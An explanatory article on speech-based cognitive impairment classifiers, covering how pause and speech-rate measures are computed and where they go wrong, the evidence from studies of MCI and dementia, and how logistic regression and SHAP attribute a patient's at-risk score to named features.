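# Explaining speech-based cognitive impairment classifiers to clinicians: pauses, speech rate and other features behind an at-risk score

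## What the classifiers do and what an explanation of one can tell

A speech-based cognitive impairment classifier is a computer program that estimates from a recording of a person's speech whether their memory and thinking have declined. Its output, the at-risk score, is usually a probability of impairment or a class such as healthy, mildly impaired or dementia. Developers train the program on recordings of people whose condition clinicians already know, and it learns statistical links between speech and diagnosis. Pauses (silences within a person's speech) and speech rate (words or syllables per unit of time) are among the features it can link to a diagnosis. An explanation gives some account of how the program produced the score. For example, a doctor who receives a probability of 0.7 might also learn that long silences raised it and a wide vocabulary lowered it.

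### The conditions and how doctors diagnose them

Dementia is a decline in memory, language or reasoning severe enough to interfere with everyday life. Its most common cause is Alzheimer's disease, which usually progresses over years. In mild cognitive impairment (MCI), the decline shows up on tests but the person can still live independently. An estimated 57 million people were living with dementia in 2019, and the number is projected to reach 153 million by 2050, according to figures cited in *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* (Shankar, Goh and colleagues, 2025).

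Because no single test settles the diagnosis, clinicians combine the patient's history, cognitive tests, questions about daily functioning, blood tests and sometimes brain scans. Two widely used short tests are the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), each scored out of 30. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only*, attribute the tests' popularity to low cost and easy scoring, but note that the MMSE has shortcomings in early dementia.

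Labelling someone as having MCI involves a lot of judgement. For the Chinese and English recordings described in *Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English* (2024), a neuropsychologist checked that the person reported a decline, showed impairment on a memory test (with the cut-off at 1.5 standard deviations below the norm), still functioned independently, as confirmed in an interview with someone close to them, and did not have dementia. A classifier learns to reproduce such labels, so its score is a guess, from speech alone, at what this kind of assessment would conclude.

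The main argument for guessing at cognitive impairment from speech is that almost anyone can record a minute of talk. Full neuropsychological assessment, by contrast, takes time and trained staff, and brain scans are expensive, as Shankar and colleagues point out.

### Speech tasks and corpora

The most common task is to describe the Cookie Theft picture, a line drawing of a kitchen where a sink overflows while children take cookies from a cupboard. The picture comes from a test battery for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Nine of the 13 studies that Shankar and colleagues reviewed used picture description, and seven of those used this picture. The task typically takes one to three minutes. Because every speaker describes the same scene, researchers can compare what people mention and how they say it.

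In a verbal fluency test, the speaker names as many animals or words beginning with F as possible within a time limit. The recording is a series of single words with silences while the speaker searches for the next one, and these silences have a different meaning from silences in the middle of a sentence. Story recall asks the person to retell a short story immediately and again after a delay. In a related task from TalkBank's *DementiaBank Protocol*, the speaker looks through a Cinderella picture book and then tells the story without it. The five datasets in *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks* (2026) include recordings of Spanish speakers reading aloud the opening of *Don Quixote* and Japanese speakers in free conversation with a psychiatrist.

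Most of this work relies on a handful of corpora. The oldest in regular use is the Pitt corpus, which researchers at the University of Pittsburgh recorded in the 1980s. It is now in DementiaBank, an online archive of speech from people with dementia. TalkBank, the parent archive, lists 104 controls, 208 people with dementia and 85 people with an unknown diagnosis. Both the controls and the dementia group described the Cookie Theft picture. Only the dementia group recorded the fluency, recall and sentence-construction tasks, so a classifier cannot learn what healthy speech sounds like from those recordings alone.

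In *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020) built the ADReSS benchmark from the Pitt picture descriptions. It covers 78 people with Alzheimer's disease and 78 without, matched for age and gender, and includes both audio and transcripts. The groups differ widely in average MMSE score, which in the training portion was 17.0 for the patients and 29.1 for the others. A year later, Luz and colleagues released ADReSSo without transcripts, so entrants had to work from the audio or use automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns a recording into text. Its diagnostic set has 237 recordings, 166 for training and 71 for testing, according to *VoxCog* (2026). Entrants used a separate set of 105 fluency recordings to predict which patients would decline over two years.

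The dataset from PREPARE, a prize competition sponsored by the US National Institute on Aging, is much larger. Zolnoori, Azadmaleki and colleagues, who entered the competition, report 2,058 participants in *National Institute on Aging PREPARE Challenge* (2025), of whom 1,140 were healthy, 268 had MCI and 650 had Alzheimer's disease. There were 1,655 English speakers, 360 Spanish speakers and 43 Mandarin speakers. The clips last at most 30 seconds and come from ten source corpora, according to *The Voice of Equity* (2026).

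Studies of these classifiers include few people with MCI, who made up 178 of roughly 2,800 participants (6.4%) across the 13 studies reviewed by Shankar and colleagues. Most published accuracy figures therefore describe how well a program distinguishes people with established dementia from healthy people, which is easier than detecting the mild decline that a screening test is meant to find.

### Two families of classifier

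One family of classifiers uses software to compute a fixed list of named measures from the recording or transcript, and a conventional statistical model learns how to combine them. For ADReSS, Luz and colleagues tried several such lists. The shortest had 13 measures, covering the durations of pauses and stretches of speech, the number of those stretches and the speech rate. eGeMAPS had 88 measures of pitch, loudness and voice quality. ComParE had 6,373, some with names that few clinicians could interpret, such as norms of segment lengths after smoothing with a moving-average filter. The team took 34 more measures from the transcripts, including the ratio of different words to total words.

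On the 48 test speakers, half of them patients, the 13 timing measures gave an average accuracy of 60.4% across five types of model, compared with 55.0% for ComParE and 71.7% for the transcript measures. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the timing measures and ComParE amounts to two or three speakers, too few to rank them, but the transcript measures were clearly ahead of both. In this test, timing alone provided limited information about the diagnosis.

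The other family of classifiers works from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a stretch of speech or text. These networks have already been trained on huge amounts of speech or text. Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 process audio, while BERT and its relatives process transcripts. SpeechCARE, which Zolnoori and colleagues built for PREPARE, uses one network of each type. It cuts a 30-second clip into overlapping five-second pieces, and a multilingual version of HuBERT turns each piece into 250 embeddings, up to 1,750 in total. Further layers condense these into one summary. A text network produces a summary of the transcript, and the system then weights and combines the two summaries and the speaker's age to produce probabilities that the speaker is healthy, has MCI or has Alzheimer's disease.

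No number in that chain was designed to represent pauses or speech rate. All the top entries in the competition's speech track used embeddings. In *Meet the winners of Phase 2 of the PREPARE Challenge*, Wetstone, the organisers' data scientist, explains that embeddings are hard to interpret because training shapes them only for predictive power, whereas engineers design measures such as pitch from what they know about speech.

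The two families can be compared on sensitivity, the share of impaired people a classifier flags, and specificity, the share of unimpaired people it doesn't flag. Both depend on the score threshold for flagging someone, so researchers also report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen impaired person scores higher than a randomly chosen unimpaired one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

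On the PREPARE data, Zolnoori and colleagues found an AUC of 0.80 for a model with 6,848 named acoustic measures, 0.84 for the multilingual HuBERT and 0.78 for a version of wav2vec 2.0. The difference was larger for transcripts, where named linguistic measures reached 0.70 and the best text network reached 0.83. The full system reached 0.88. Embeddings usually perform better, but for sound the gain on this dataset was small enough that a clinic might reasonably choose a model it can interpret instead.

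### Screening from an ordinary consultation

All the corpora above come from arranged recording sessions, usually with a set task. Colonel, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment*, instead clipped small recorders to patients during routine primary care visits. *JAMA Neurology* published the study in June 2026. The patients were at least 55 years old, spoke English and had no diagnosis of MCI or dementia. The team trained the classifiers on recordings of 787 patients in New York and kept those of 179 patients in Chicago for an external test. Each New York patient took the MoCA straight after the visit, and the researchers classified about 21% as impaired because they scored at least one standard deviation below the norm for their age and education.

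The team divided each conversation into 30-second segments, computed five sets of acoustic features and trained a separate model on each set. The models scored every segment, and the researchers combined the scores into one probability per patient. The models did not use the words spoken directly. Whisper embeddings performed best, with an AUC of 0.733 in New York and 0.727 in Chicago. The best AUC for eGeMAPS in New York was 0.638, and a model built on prosody (the melody, energy and timing of speech) had an AUC of 0.607 in Chicago on audio of the patient alone.

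An AUC of 0.73 is modest beside the 0.76 to 0.94 that Shankar and colleagues found in their review, but those studies mostly compared known patients with healthy volunteers, while nobody in this study had a diagnosis. The result also held up in a second city, which counts in its favour. Errors would still be frequent in practice. At the threshold the team chose for Chicago, sensitivity was 68.2% and specificity 63.6%. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them impaired, the program would flag about 136 impaired patients and 291 others. Roughly three in ten flags would be right, close to the 30.4% in the study. Psychiatric News' *Assessing Cognitive Status With Acoustics* (2026) reports that the proportion would fall to 16% if only 10% of a clinic's patients were impaired, and describes the likely use as a first pass to decide who should take a MoCA.

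Colonel and colleagues also explained their prosody model using SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among its input features. They found that more variable pause durations and more energy in unvoiced sound pushed the estimate towards impairment. They did not explain the Whisper model, which produced the headline figures. EMJ's news summary, *Acoustic Analysis Shows Promise for Cognitive Impairment Screening*, reports the findings on pitch and timing beside the Whisper model's accuracy without distinguishing the two models. A doctor who read only the summary would credit the features to the wrong classifier.

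### Kinds of explanation

The feature ranking from Chicago is a global explanation, which describes how a model behaves over a whole group. A doctor seeing one patient needs a local explanation, which covers that patient's score. The two can differ. For example, variable pauses may raise scores across a clinic but have no effect on the score of a patient who pauses evenly and scored high for another reason.

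SHAP is also a post hoc method, meaning that it analyses a model that is already finished. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree in which every branch tests a measure that a person can check. A model with named inputs is not necessarily interpretable. The prosody model in the Chicago test had named inputs, but it added together the outputs of many decision trees, and the researchers needed SHAP because nobody could follow the sum by eye. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026), a review of 30 studies of neural models, presents the choice as a trade-off in which interpretable models tend to be less accurate.

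An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model used, and plausible if it sounds right to an expert. All 43 Mandarin speakers in PREPARE had MCI, so a classifier trained on those data could give a Mandarin speaker a high score for the language alone. If she also paused a lot, an explanation that cited her pauses would satisfy most neurologists but be wrong. Expert approval can't reveal this mistake, because the explanation agrees with what experts already believe about dementia. Yet most studies in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* relied on the researchers' own qualitative reading of the output, and none tested the explanations with clinicians or other users.

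### What a clinician may want from one

The most obvious use of an explanation is to check the score. Shankar and colleagues want clinicians to be able to verify that a prediction rests on appropriate features. This requires an explanation that is local, faithful and expressed in terms the clinician can confirm. A clinician can confirm a long silence at a given second of the recording by playing it back, but can't do the same for the 212th number in an embedding.

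Finding an error requires slightly different information. Zolnoori and colleagues found 22 files in the PREPARE transcripts that contained only the clinician's voice. They removed these from training but kept the clinician's speech in the other files because it improved performance. Part of a patient's score may therefore come from the interviewer's speech. An explanation that marks the influential moments in the recording would reveal this quickly, while a line such as "mean pause: high" would not show whose pauses they were.

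A doctor may also hope the explanation will guide further testing. If a narrow vocabulary drove the score, it would make sense to test naming and language more closely. But where every flagged patient goes on to take the same MoCA, which already covers naming, language, memory and attention, the explanation does not change the next step. It would matter more to a specialist choosing among longer assessments.

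Finally, the patient and family will ask what the result means, and Shankar and colleagues warn that an opaque prediction makes that conversation harder. An explanation helps only if the doctor is clear that it describes the program. "The program gave weight to your pauses" does not establish that disease caused the pauses, which might equally come from tiredness, poor hearing or a habit of thinking before speaking. For a patient flagged under the conditions of the Chicago test, it is more useful to hear first that about seven in ten people with the same flag did not meet the study's definition of impairment.

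## Measuring pauses and speech rate from a recording

Software usually measures pauses and speech rate in six steps. It separates the patient's voice from the interviewer's, finds the stretches that contain speech, transcribes them, matches each word to a time in the recording, applies a threshold to decide which silences count as pauses, and computes the measures. A mistake at any step changes the measures, so an explanation based on them, such as that long pauses raised a patient's score, will reflect that mistake.

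### The measures

Suppose a patient describes a picture for 60 seconds. The patient says 96 words (130 syllables) and makes 14 pauses of at least 250 milliseconds (ms). The pauses total 18 seconds, which leaves 42 seconds of speaking time.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pause count | number of silences at or above the threshold | 14 |
| Mean pause | total pause time ÷ pause count | 18 ÷ 14 = 1.29 s |
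| Pause proportion | total pause time ÷ length of sample | 18 ÷ 60 = 30% |
| Speech rate | words ÷ length of sample | 96 words a minute |
| Articulation rate | syllables ÷ speaking time | 130 ÷ 42 = 3.1 syllables a second |

Speech rate falls when a person pauses more or pronounces words more slowly. Articulation rate excludes pauses, so a low speech rate with an ordinary articulation rate suggests that pauses are the cause. Units vary between studies. *Acoustic Speech Analysis in Alzheimer's Disease* (Saeedi, Hetjens and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), defines speech rate in words per minute and articulation rate by phonemes, the individual sounds in a word. Other researchers count syllables for both.

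"Um" and "uh" are filled pauses. Researchers usually count them separately from silent pauses because the voice continues through them. The review *Assessment of Language Impairments Towards Identifying Markers for Early Diagnosis* treats them as signs of hesitation, but they are not in themselves signs of decline. When Engelhardt and Markostamou (2024) asked 154 adults to retell a story, younger adults said "um" more often than older adults. How often people said "uh" was related to their working memory and their ability to suppress unwanted responses.

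### Separating the speakers and finding the speech

Most test recordings include an interviewer. Suppose the interviewer in the example asks "Anything else?", and four seconds pass between the patient's last word before the question and the first word after it. Software that deletes the question but keeps the time will count the four seconds as a fifteenth pause. The mean pause rises to 1.47 seconds and the pause proportion to 34%, while the speech rate drops to 90 words a minute. Interviewers probably prompt more when a patient is struggling, in which case this error would exaggerate the difference between patients and healthy speakers.

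*Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition Using Acoustic, Lexical, Disfluency and Speech Pause Features* (Rohanian, Hough and Purver, 2021) counted only silences within a single speaker's turn and excluded the interviewer's pauses. *Leveraging Prompt Learning and Pause Encoding for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) removed the interviewer's words and the silences at the start and end of each recording. Removing the opening silence also removes the delay before a patient's first word, which may reflect slow thinking.

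Liu and colleagues also tested how including the interviewer's words affects a transcript-based classifier. On the ADReSS test speakers, the system that gave their best result averaged 85.0% accuracy with the patient's words alone and 79.7% with the interviewer's words included. SpeechCARE, however, performed better with the clinician's speech left in. Even when a classifier uses the clinician's speech, the pause measures should cover only the patient.

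The next step, voice activity detection, labels each short slice of audio as speech or non-speech. Background noise can hide a pause, and a patient who trails off quietly may seem to have stopped talking. Some systems skip transcription and take their timing measures directly from the sound. In *Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech*, for example, Tran, Restar and Kindo (2026) measured the lengths of voiced and unvoiced segments. In their model, unvoiced length mattered more for MCI than for the other groups, which they interpret as a sign of longer pauses. But unvoiced length is only a rough substitute for pause length, because it also includes sounds such as "s" and "f", which are made without vibrating the vocal cords.

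Speech detection also helps keep false words out of the transcript. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, sometimes produces words that nobody said when the audio contains no speech. In *Infusing Acoustic Pause Context into Text-Based Dementia Assessment*, Braun, Bayerl and colleagues (2024) first ran a speech detector called Silero to prevent this and to get more accurate word times. Without such a check, false words could fill the long silences that a clinician would most want to know about.

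### Transcribing the words

Word error rate, the standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes, is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in a human transcript. In *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026) tested three recognisers on recordings of 208 German speakers from nine memory clinics. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on ADReSS.

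| Recordings | Recogniser | Healthy | MCI | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARLO, picture description | Whisper | 7.6% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| PARLO, story recall | Whisper | 10.8% | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| PARLO, story recall | Parakeet | 11.7% | 19.1% | 37.4% |
| ADReSS, picture description | Whisper | 28.5% | no MCI group | 40.1% |
| ADReSS, picture description | wav2vec 2.0, best version | 36.0% | no MCI group | 50.5% |

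Errors were more common in patients' speech in every row. Whisper did far better on the PARLO recordings, which were all made in quiet rooms on the same model of iPad, than on ADReSS, whose audio dates from the 1980s. The gap between groups depends on the task. In PARLO's animal-naming test, Whisper had a higher error rate for speakers with MCI (21.6%) than for those with dementia (18.9%). *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found no reliable effect of MCI on word error rate, speech rate or articulation rate when people gave a voice assistant short commands, which leave little room for hesitation.

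The word error rate doesn't show how inaccurate the timing measures are, because the three kinds of error affect them differently. If the recogniser writes "cooking" for "cookie", the word count stays the same. If it misses a word, the count falls and a false gap opens in the transcript. Missing ten of the 96 words in the example would reduce the measured speech rate to 86 words a minute. Recognisers fail more often on patients' speech, so part of the slowness measured in patients may come from the recogniser. This could make a classifier more accurate, because failed recognition is a clue to the diagnosis, but "slow speech" would then be the wrong explanation of the score.

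Fillers cause a related problem, because many recognisers omit them. Suppose the invented speaker says "um" four times, for half a second each, and each "um" falls between two of the 14 pauses. If the recogniser drops all four, each pair of pauses merges into one silence that includes the "um". The software now finds ten pauses totalling 20 seconds, and the mean pause rises from 1.29 to 2.0 seconds. The word error rate may not reflect this. Braun and colleagues normalised fillers before comparing transcripts for the PARLO figures, so a dropped "um" probably didn't count as an error.

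Rohanian and colleagues chose IBM's Watson recogniser because it keeps hesitation markers, and accepted a word error rate of 32.8% on the ten transcripts they checked. *Linguistic and Audio Embedding-Based Machine Learning for Alzheimer's Dementia* (2025) compared four recognisers for similar reasons, including CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to transcribe every filler and false start. Repetitions and broken-off words are even harder to transcribe. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) reports 73–78% accuracy on interrupted or repeated phrases, but only 30–56% on single words. If a patient says "the the st- stool", the transcript may show only a gap followed by "the stool".

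### Timing the words and choosing a threshold

A pause is the gap between the end of one word and the start of the next, so the software needs a start and end time for every word. Forced alignment finds these times by matching a finished transcript to the sounds in the audio. Liu and colleagues used forced alignment with human transcripts. Pu and Zhang (2025), in *Integrating Pause Information with Word Embeddings in Language Models*, used WhisperX, which combines Whisper's transcript with speech detection and its own alignment.

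An error of 100 ms changes the measured length of a two-second pause by 5%, but that of a 200 ms pause by half. The alignment method can also determine whether a study finds a difference between groups. *Speech pause distribution as an early marker for Alzheimer's disease* (Pastoriza-Domínguez, Torre and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier story-retelling study in which phonation rate distinguished people with MCI from healthy people under forced alignment but not under manual annotation.

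The threshold excludes the brief silences that occur within fluent speech, such as when the lips close in the middle of "apple". Hale, He and colleagues (2025), in *Automated pause analysis of connected speech from story recall*, counted silences longer than 80 ms. Saeedi and colleagues found thresholds of 100 and 150 ms in the studies they pooled, and Rohanian and colleagues ignored silences under 500 ms.

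In the 60-second example, raising the threshold from 250 to 500 ms removes five short pauses that total 1.8 seconds. The remaining nine total 16.2 seconds, so the mean pause rises 40%, from 1.29 to 1.8 seconds, although the speech is unchanged. The pause proportion falls from 30% to 27% and the articulation rate from 3.1 to 3.0 syllables a second, because the short silences now count as speaking time. Speech rate stays at 96 words a minute because it doesn't depend on the threshold. A clinic therefore can't compare a patient's mean pause with reference values computed at another threshold.

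Many systems also sort pauses into bins by duration and mark each pause in the transcript with its bin, so that a text-based neural network can process the pauses along with the words. The bins vary widely from system to system.

| Source | Duration bins, in seconds |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | under 0.5; 0.5–2; over 2 |
| Rohanian and colleagues | 0.5–1.5; 1.5 and over |
| Braun and colleagues, from ADReSS data | 0.05–0.5; 0.5–2; over 2 |
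| Braun and colleagues, from radio interviews | six bins from 0.05 upwards, divided at 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1 and 2 |
| Braun and colleagues, from a picture-story study | 0.2–0.6; 0.6–1.5; 1.5 and over |
| Pu and Zhang | steps of 0.01, up to 3 |

Braun and colleagues (2024) compared three of these schemes on the same German picture descriptions. Adding the ADReSS bins to the words raised the AUC from 0.844 to 0.882 for telling dementia from healthy speech, while the other two schemes added at most 0.01. The bins were of almost no use for the harder task of telling MCI from healthy speech, where the AUC was 0.578 with the words alone and between 0.524 and 0.585 with the bins. The team also tested a marker that recorded where each pause fell but not how long it lasted. This marker reached an AUC of 0.795 for telling MCI from dementia, higher than any of the schemes with durations. The groups had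 only about 60 to 80 people each, so the ranking could easily change with new speakers.

Other studies report similarly mixed results. Pu and Zhang rebuilt an earlier method with three bins and found that it raised accuracy from 70.8% to 77.1% on ADReSS but lowered it from 80.3% to 74.6% on ADReSSo. Rohanian and colleagues gained five percentage points, or three or four of the 71 speakers, on the ADReSSo diagnostic test by adding pauses and disfluencies to the words. The same features made their predictions of later decline slightly worse.

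Even if every pause is timed perfectly, the mean is a poor summary of a person's pauses. Pastoriza-Domínguez and colleagues found that pause lengths follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Most pauses are short and a few are very long. If the bell curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median pause is e^μ and the mean pause is e^(μ + σ²/2). The mean can therefore rise because pauses are typically longer or because they vary more, and a clinician who sees only the mean can't tell which.

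An error in one pause shifts the mean pause length more in a short recording. If a ringing phone stretches one pause by four seconds, the mean in the 60-second example rises from 1.29 to 1.57 seconds. In a 30-second clip like those in the PREPARE competition, with half as many pauses, it would rise to 1.86 seconds.

### What studies find in MCI and dementia

The most direct summary of the evidence is *Speech pause and speech rate for evaluating Alzheimer's and mild cognitive impairment* (Cohen, Divers and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of automated measurements. Its 13 pause studies covered 170 people with Alzheimer's disease, 276 with MCI and 492 healthy older adults. Eight of the studies also measured speech rate. Pauses were longer than in healthy speakers by 1.20 standard deviations in Alzheimer's disease and 0.62 in MCI. Speech rate differed less, by 0.66 and 0.27.

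If the values in each group form bell curves of equal width, these figures mean that a random person with Alzheimer's disease would have longer pauses than a random healthy person about 80% of the time. For MCI, the figure is 67%. The person with Alzheimer's disease would speak more slowly than the healthy person 68% of the time, and the person with MCI would do so 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Speech rate alone is therefore very weak evidence of MCI, and many healthy people pause longer than many people with MCI.

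The size of the pause effect varied considerably between studies. Cohen and colleagues found the largest differences in memory tasks, but their conference poster of the same title adds that the effect of task was not statistically significant and that the analysis had too few studies to test it well. Cohen disclosed in a conference abstract on the same work that he part-owns Quantic Innovations, a company that provides digital measurement of behaviour for clinical research and care.

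Saeedi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about pauses. Across 11 studies with 386 people with Alzheimer's disease and 614 healthy people, they found clear differences in speech rate and articulation rate but no clear difference in mean pause. Mean pause was an estimated 0.30 seconds longer in patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 seconds shorter to 0.71 seconds longer. They suspect that inconsistent pause thresholds contributed to the variation in results. They also had at most four studies for any measure, and six of the 11 studies used reading aloud, which doesn't require speakers to search for words. Pauses may still differ between the groups, but the finding is a good reason to distrust a mean pause reported without its threshold and task.

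Hale and colleagues' results show that timing measures depend on the speaking task. They compared 25 people with MCI and 25 similar people without impairment as they retold a story after a delay. The MCI group had longer pauses and a higher pause proportion, with effect sizes (rank correlations) of 0.37 and 0.34, where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. The two groups paused about equally often. They differed more in how long they spoke (0.62), with the MCI group telling shorter stories, presumably because they remembered less. In the team's earlier study of the Cookie Theft picture, the impaired group had spoken for longer than the healthy group. A classifier that learned from picture descriptions to treat long recordings as a sign of impairment would therefore be wrong about story recall.

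Some of the disagreement may also come from the MCI label, which covers people with different problems. Pastoriza-Domínguez and colleagues divided 57 people with MCI into those who had trouble storing new memories and those who could store them but had trouble retrieving them. The first group's pauses were longer and more variable when telling a story from pictures. Among those the team followed up, ten people in the first group and one in the second developed Alzheimer's disease within three years. The groups were small, but pauses may be more informative about some people with MCI than an average over everyone with the label suggests.

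### Why thinking might affect timing

The usual explanation for the longer pauses is difficulty finding words. To mention the stool in the Cookie Theft picture, a speaker has to recognise it, retrieve the word "stool" and plan its sounds. If retrieval is slow, the speaker falls silent, says "um" or settles for "that thing". *Integrating acoustic, prosodic, and phonological features for automatic Alzheimer's detection* links slow speech to word retrieval in this way. If the explanation is right, pauses should be more common before words that are hard to retrieve. Braun and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work that found such a pattern in mild Alzheimer's disease, with more pauses inside clauses, especially before nouns. In moderate disease, pauses at the start of clauses were more frequent, which might reflect trouble planning what to say.

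Trouble finding words can't easily explain everything, however. It should barely change articulation rate, which excludes pauses, yet Saeedi and colleagues found a lower articulation rate in Alzheimer's disease, with closely matching results across studies. They propose that the disease also impairs the coordination of speech movements. But a lower rate doesn't establish this, because patients might instead stretch their words while searching for the next one, and silences shorter than the pause threshold count as speaking time. Parkinson's disease and other conditions that affect movement also slow speech.

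Research on healthy adults links speech timing to executive function, the abilities people use to plan, concentrate and switch between tasks. In *Natural Speech Analysis Can Reveal Individual Differences in Executive Function*, Wei, Kulzhabayeva and colleagues (2025) first tested 67 people aged 65 to 75, who each described two pictures for a minute. According to Petrova (2025), in *The rhythm of your speech may offer clues to your cognitive health*, the team extracted more than 700 features and grouped many of them into eight composite scores. Only the composite for word-finding difficulty was strongly associated with executive function.

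The second study covered 174 people aged 18 to 90. This time the researchers used a separate set of recordings to group the features, and the scores for pause frequency and duration had the strongest links to verbal fluency and mental flexibility. Both studies controlled for age, gender and education, so older people talking more slowly does not fully explain the result. Weaker associations with the amount of information and the coherence of the descriptions were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

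Baycrest's *Everyday speech may reveal early signs* (2025) describes speech timing as strongly linked to executive function. But all the participants were healthy and were recorded at a single point in time, so the study can't establish that someone whose pauses grow longer is developing dementia. Even if the association is reliable across the 174 participants, it may be too weak to assess an individual.

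The finding also seems to conflict with earlier work from the same laboratory. *Slowed speech may indicate cognitive decline more accurately than forgetting words*, in The Conversation, reports a study in which 125 healthy adults aged 18 to 90 described a scene. Baycrest presented the study as showing that general talking speed matters more for brain health than difficulty finding words, which seemed to be a normal part of ageing. The 2025 study appears to give word-finding the larger role, but its word-finding composite includes speech rate as well as pauses and fillers. Someone who talks slowly but has no trouble finding words could therefore score badly on it. If a classifier used such a composite, an explanation that cited "word-finding difficulty" could be wrong, because the measure can't distinguish that difficulty from slow speech.

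## Dividing one patient's score among named speech features

Software measures a patient's pauses and speech rate, and the classifier combines them with other features into a single score. An attribution measures how much one feature raised or lowered that score. For the simplest classifiers, anyone with the model's coefficients can calculate the attributions by hand.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The total is called the log-odds. A log-odds of 0 means a probability of 50%, and higher values mean higher probabilities. Each feature's share of the total is its coefficient times the patient's distance from the average:

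share = coefficient × (patient's value − average value)

A hypothetical model scores the speaker from the 60-second example, who paused for 30% of the time and spoke 96 words a minute. An average person in this model's data has a log-odds of −1.0, or a probability of 27%.

| Feature | Patient | Average | Coefficient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause proportion | 30% | 20% | 0.08 per percentage point | +0.80 |
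| Speech rate | 96 words a minute | 120 words a minute | −0.02 per word a minute | +0.48 |

The patient's log-odds is −1.0 + 0.80 + 0.48 = 0.28, a probability of 57%. Pauses would add nothing to the score of someone who paused for exactly 20% of the time, however large the pause coefficient.

Wiechmann, Kerz and colleagues (2026) published a breakdown like this for a real patient in *Detecting CSF-validated Alzheimer's disease from spontaneous speech in German*. They recorded 22 people with Alzheimer's disease, supported by spinal fluid tests, and 22 healthy people describing the Cookie Theft picture. Their logistic regression used seven measures of the transcript and none of timing. The patient's log-odds of Alzheimer's disease rose from a starting point of −0.13 to 3.88, which raised the probability from 47% to 98%. Repetitive wording, measured by how far compression software could shrink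 the transcript, contributed 1.79. A low proportion of content words contributed 1.20, short clauses 0.48 and the other four measures 0.54 in total. The starting point is close to 50% because half the participants had Alzheimer's disease. In a clinic where the disease is rarer, the model would overstate the patient's probability unless someone adjusted the starting point.

These shares add up in log-odds but not in probabilities, which most clinicians would want to see. In the invented example, adding the pause share first raises the probability from 27% to 45%, a gain of 18 percentage points. Adding it after speech rate raises the probability from 37% to 57%, a gain of 20 points. Neither order is more correct. The problem is larger in more complex models, because the effect of one feature can depend heavily on the values of the others.

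### Shapley values

The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every possible order. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who worked together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare it to paying employees according to how much each one adds to a company's profit, averaged over all the groups of colleagues who might have turned up that day. For feature i, the formula is:

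φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The set S contains |S| features, and v(S) is the score when only those features are available. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second bracket is the change in score when feature i is added to S.

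Suppose another invented model uses pause proportion (P), speech rate (R) and pronoun share (W), which is the proportion of a patient's words that are pronouns. People with Alzheimer's disease often say "it" or "they" when they can't find a noun. The model gives one patient these scores:

| Features available | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| P | 0.50 |
| R | 0.45 |
| W | 0.35 |
| P and R | 0.55 |
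| P and W | 0.57 |
| R and W | 0.52 |
| All three | 0.64 |

Three features can come in six orders. The next table shows how much each feature adds to the score in each order.

| Order | P adds | R adds | W adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, R, W | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| P, W, R | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| R, P, W | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| R, W, P | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| W, P, R | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| W, R, P | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
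| **Average** | **0.16** | **0.11** | **0.07** |

The averages are the Shapley values. They sum to 0.34, the difference between the patient's score of 0.64 and the starting score of 0.30.

SHAP applies this idea to machine learning. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and proved that Shapley values are the only additive feature shares that meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the score, a missing feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives the same shares as the coefficient calculation above.

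### The background sample

A classifier built for three inputs can't run on one, so SHAP fills in the missing values, usually from a background sample of other people whose features the developers have measured. To find the score with only P available, SHAP combines the patient's pause proportion with the speech rate and pronoun share of one person in the sample and runs the model. It repeats this for everyone in the sample and averages the scores. The starting score of 0.30 is the model's average score for the background sample.

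The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Three features form eight sets, and the 88 features in eGeMAPS form about 3 × 10²⁶. Kernel SHAP, a method Lundberg and Lee proposed, therefore runs the model on a sample of the sets and estimates the shares by weighted linear regression. Because it samples, a second run may give slightly different shares. Chen and colleagues describe faster methods for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

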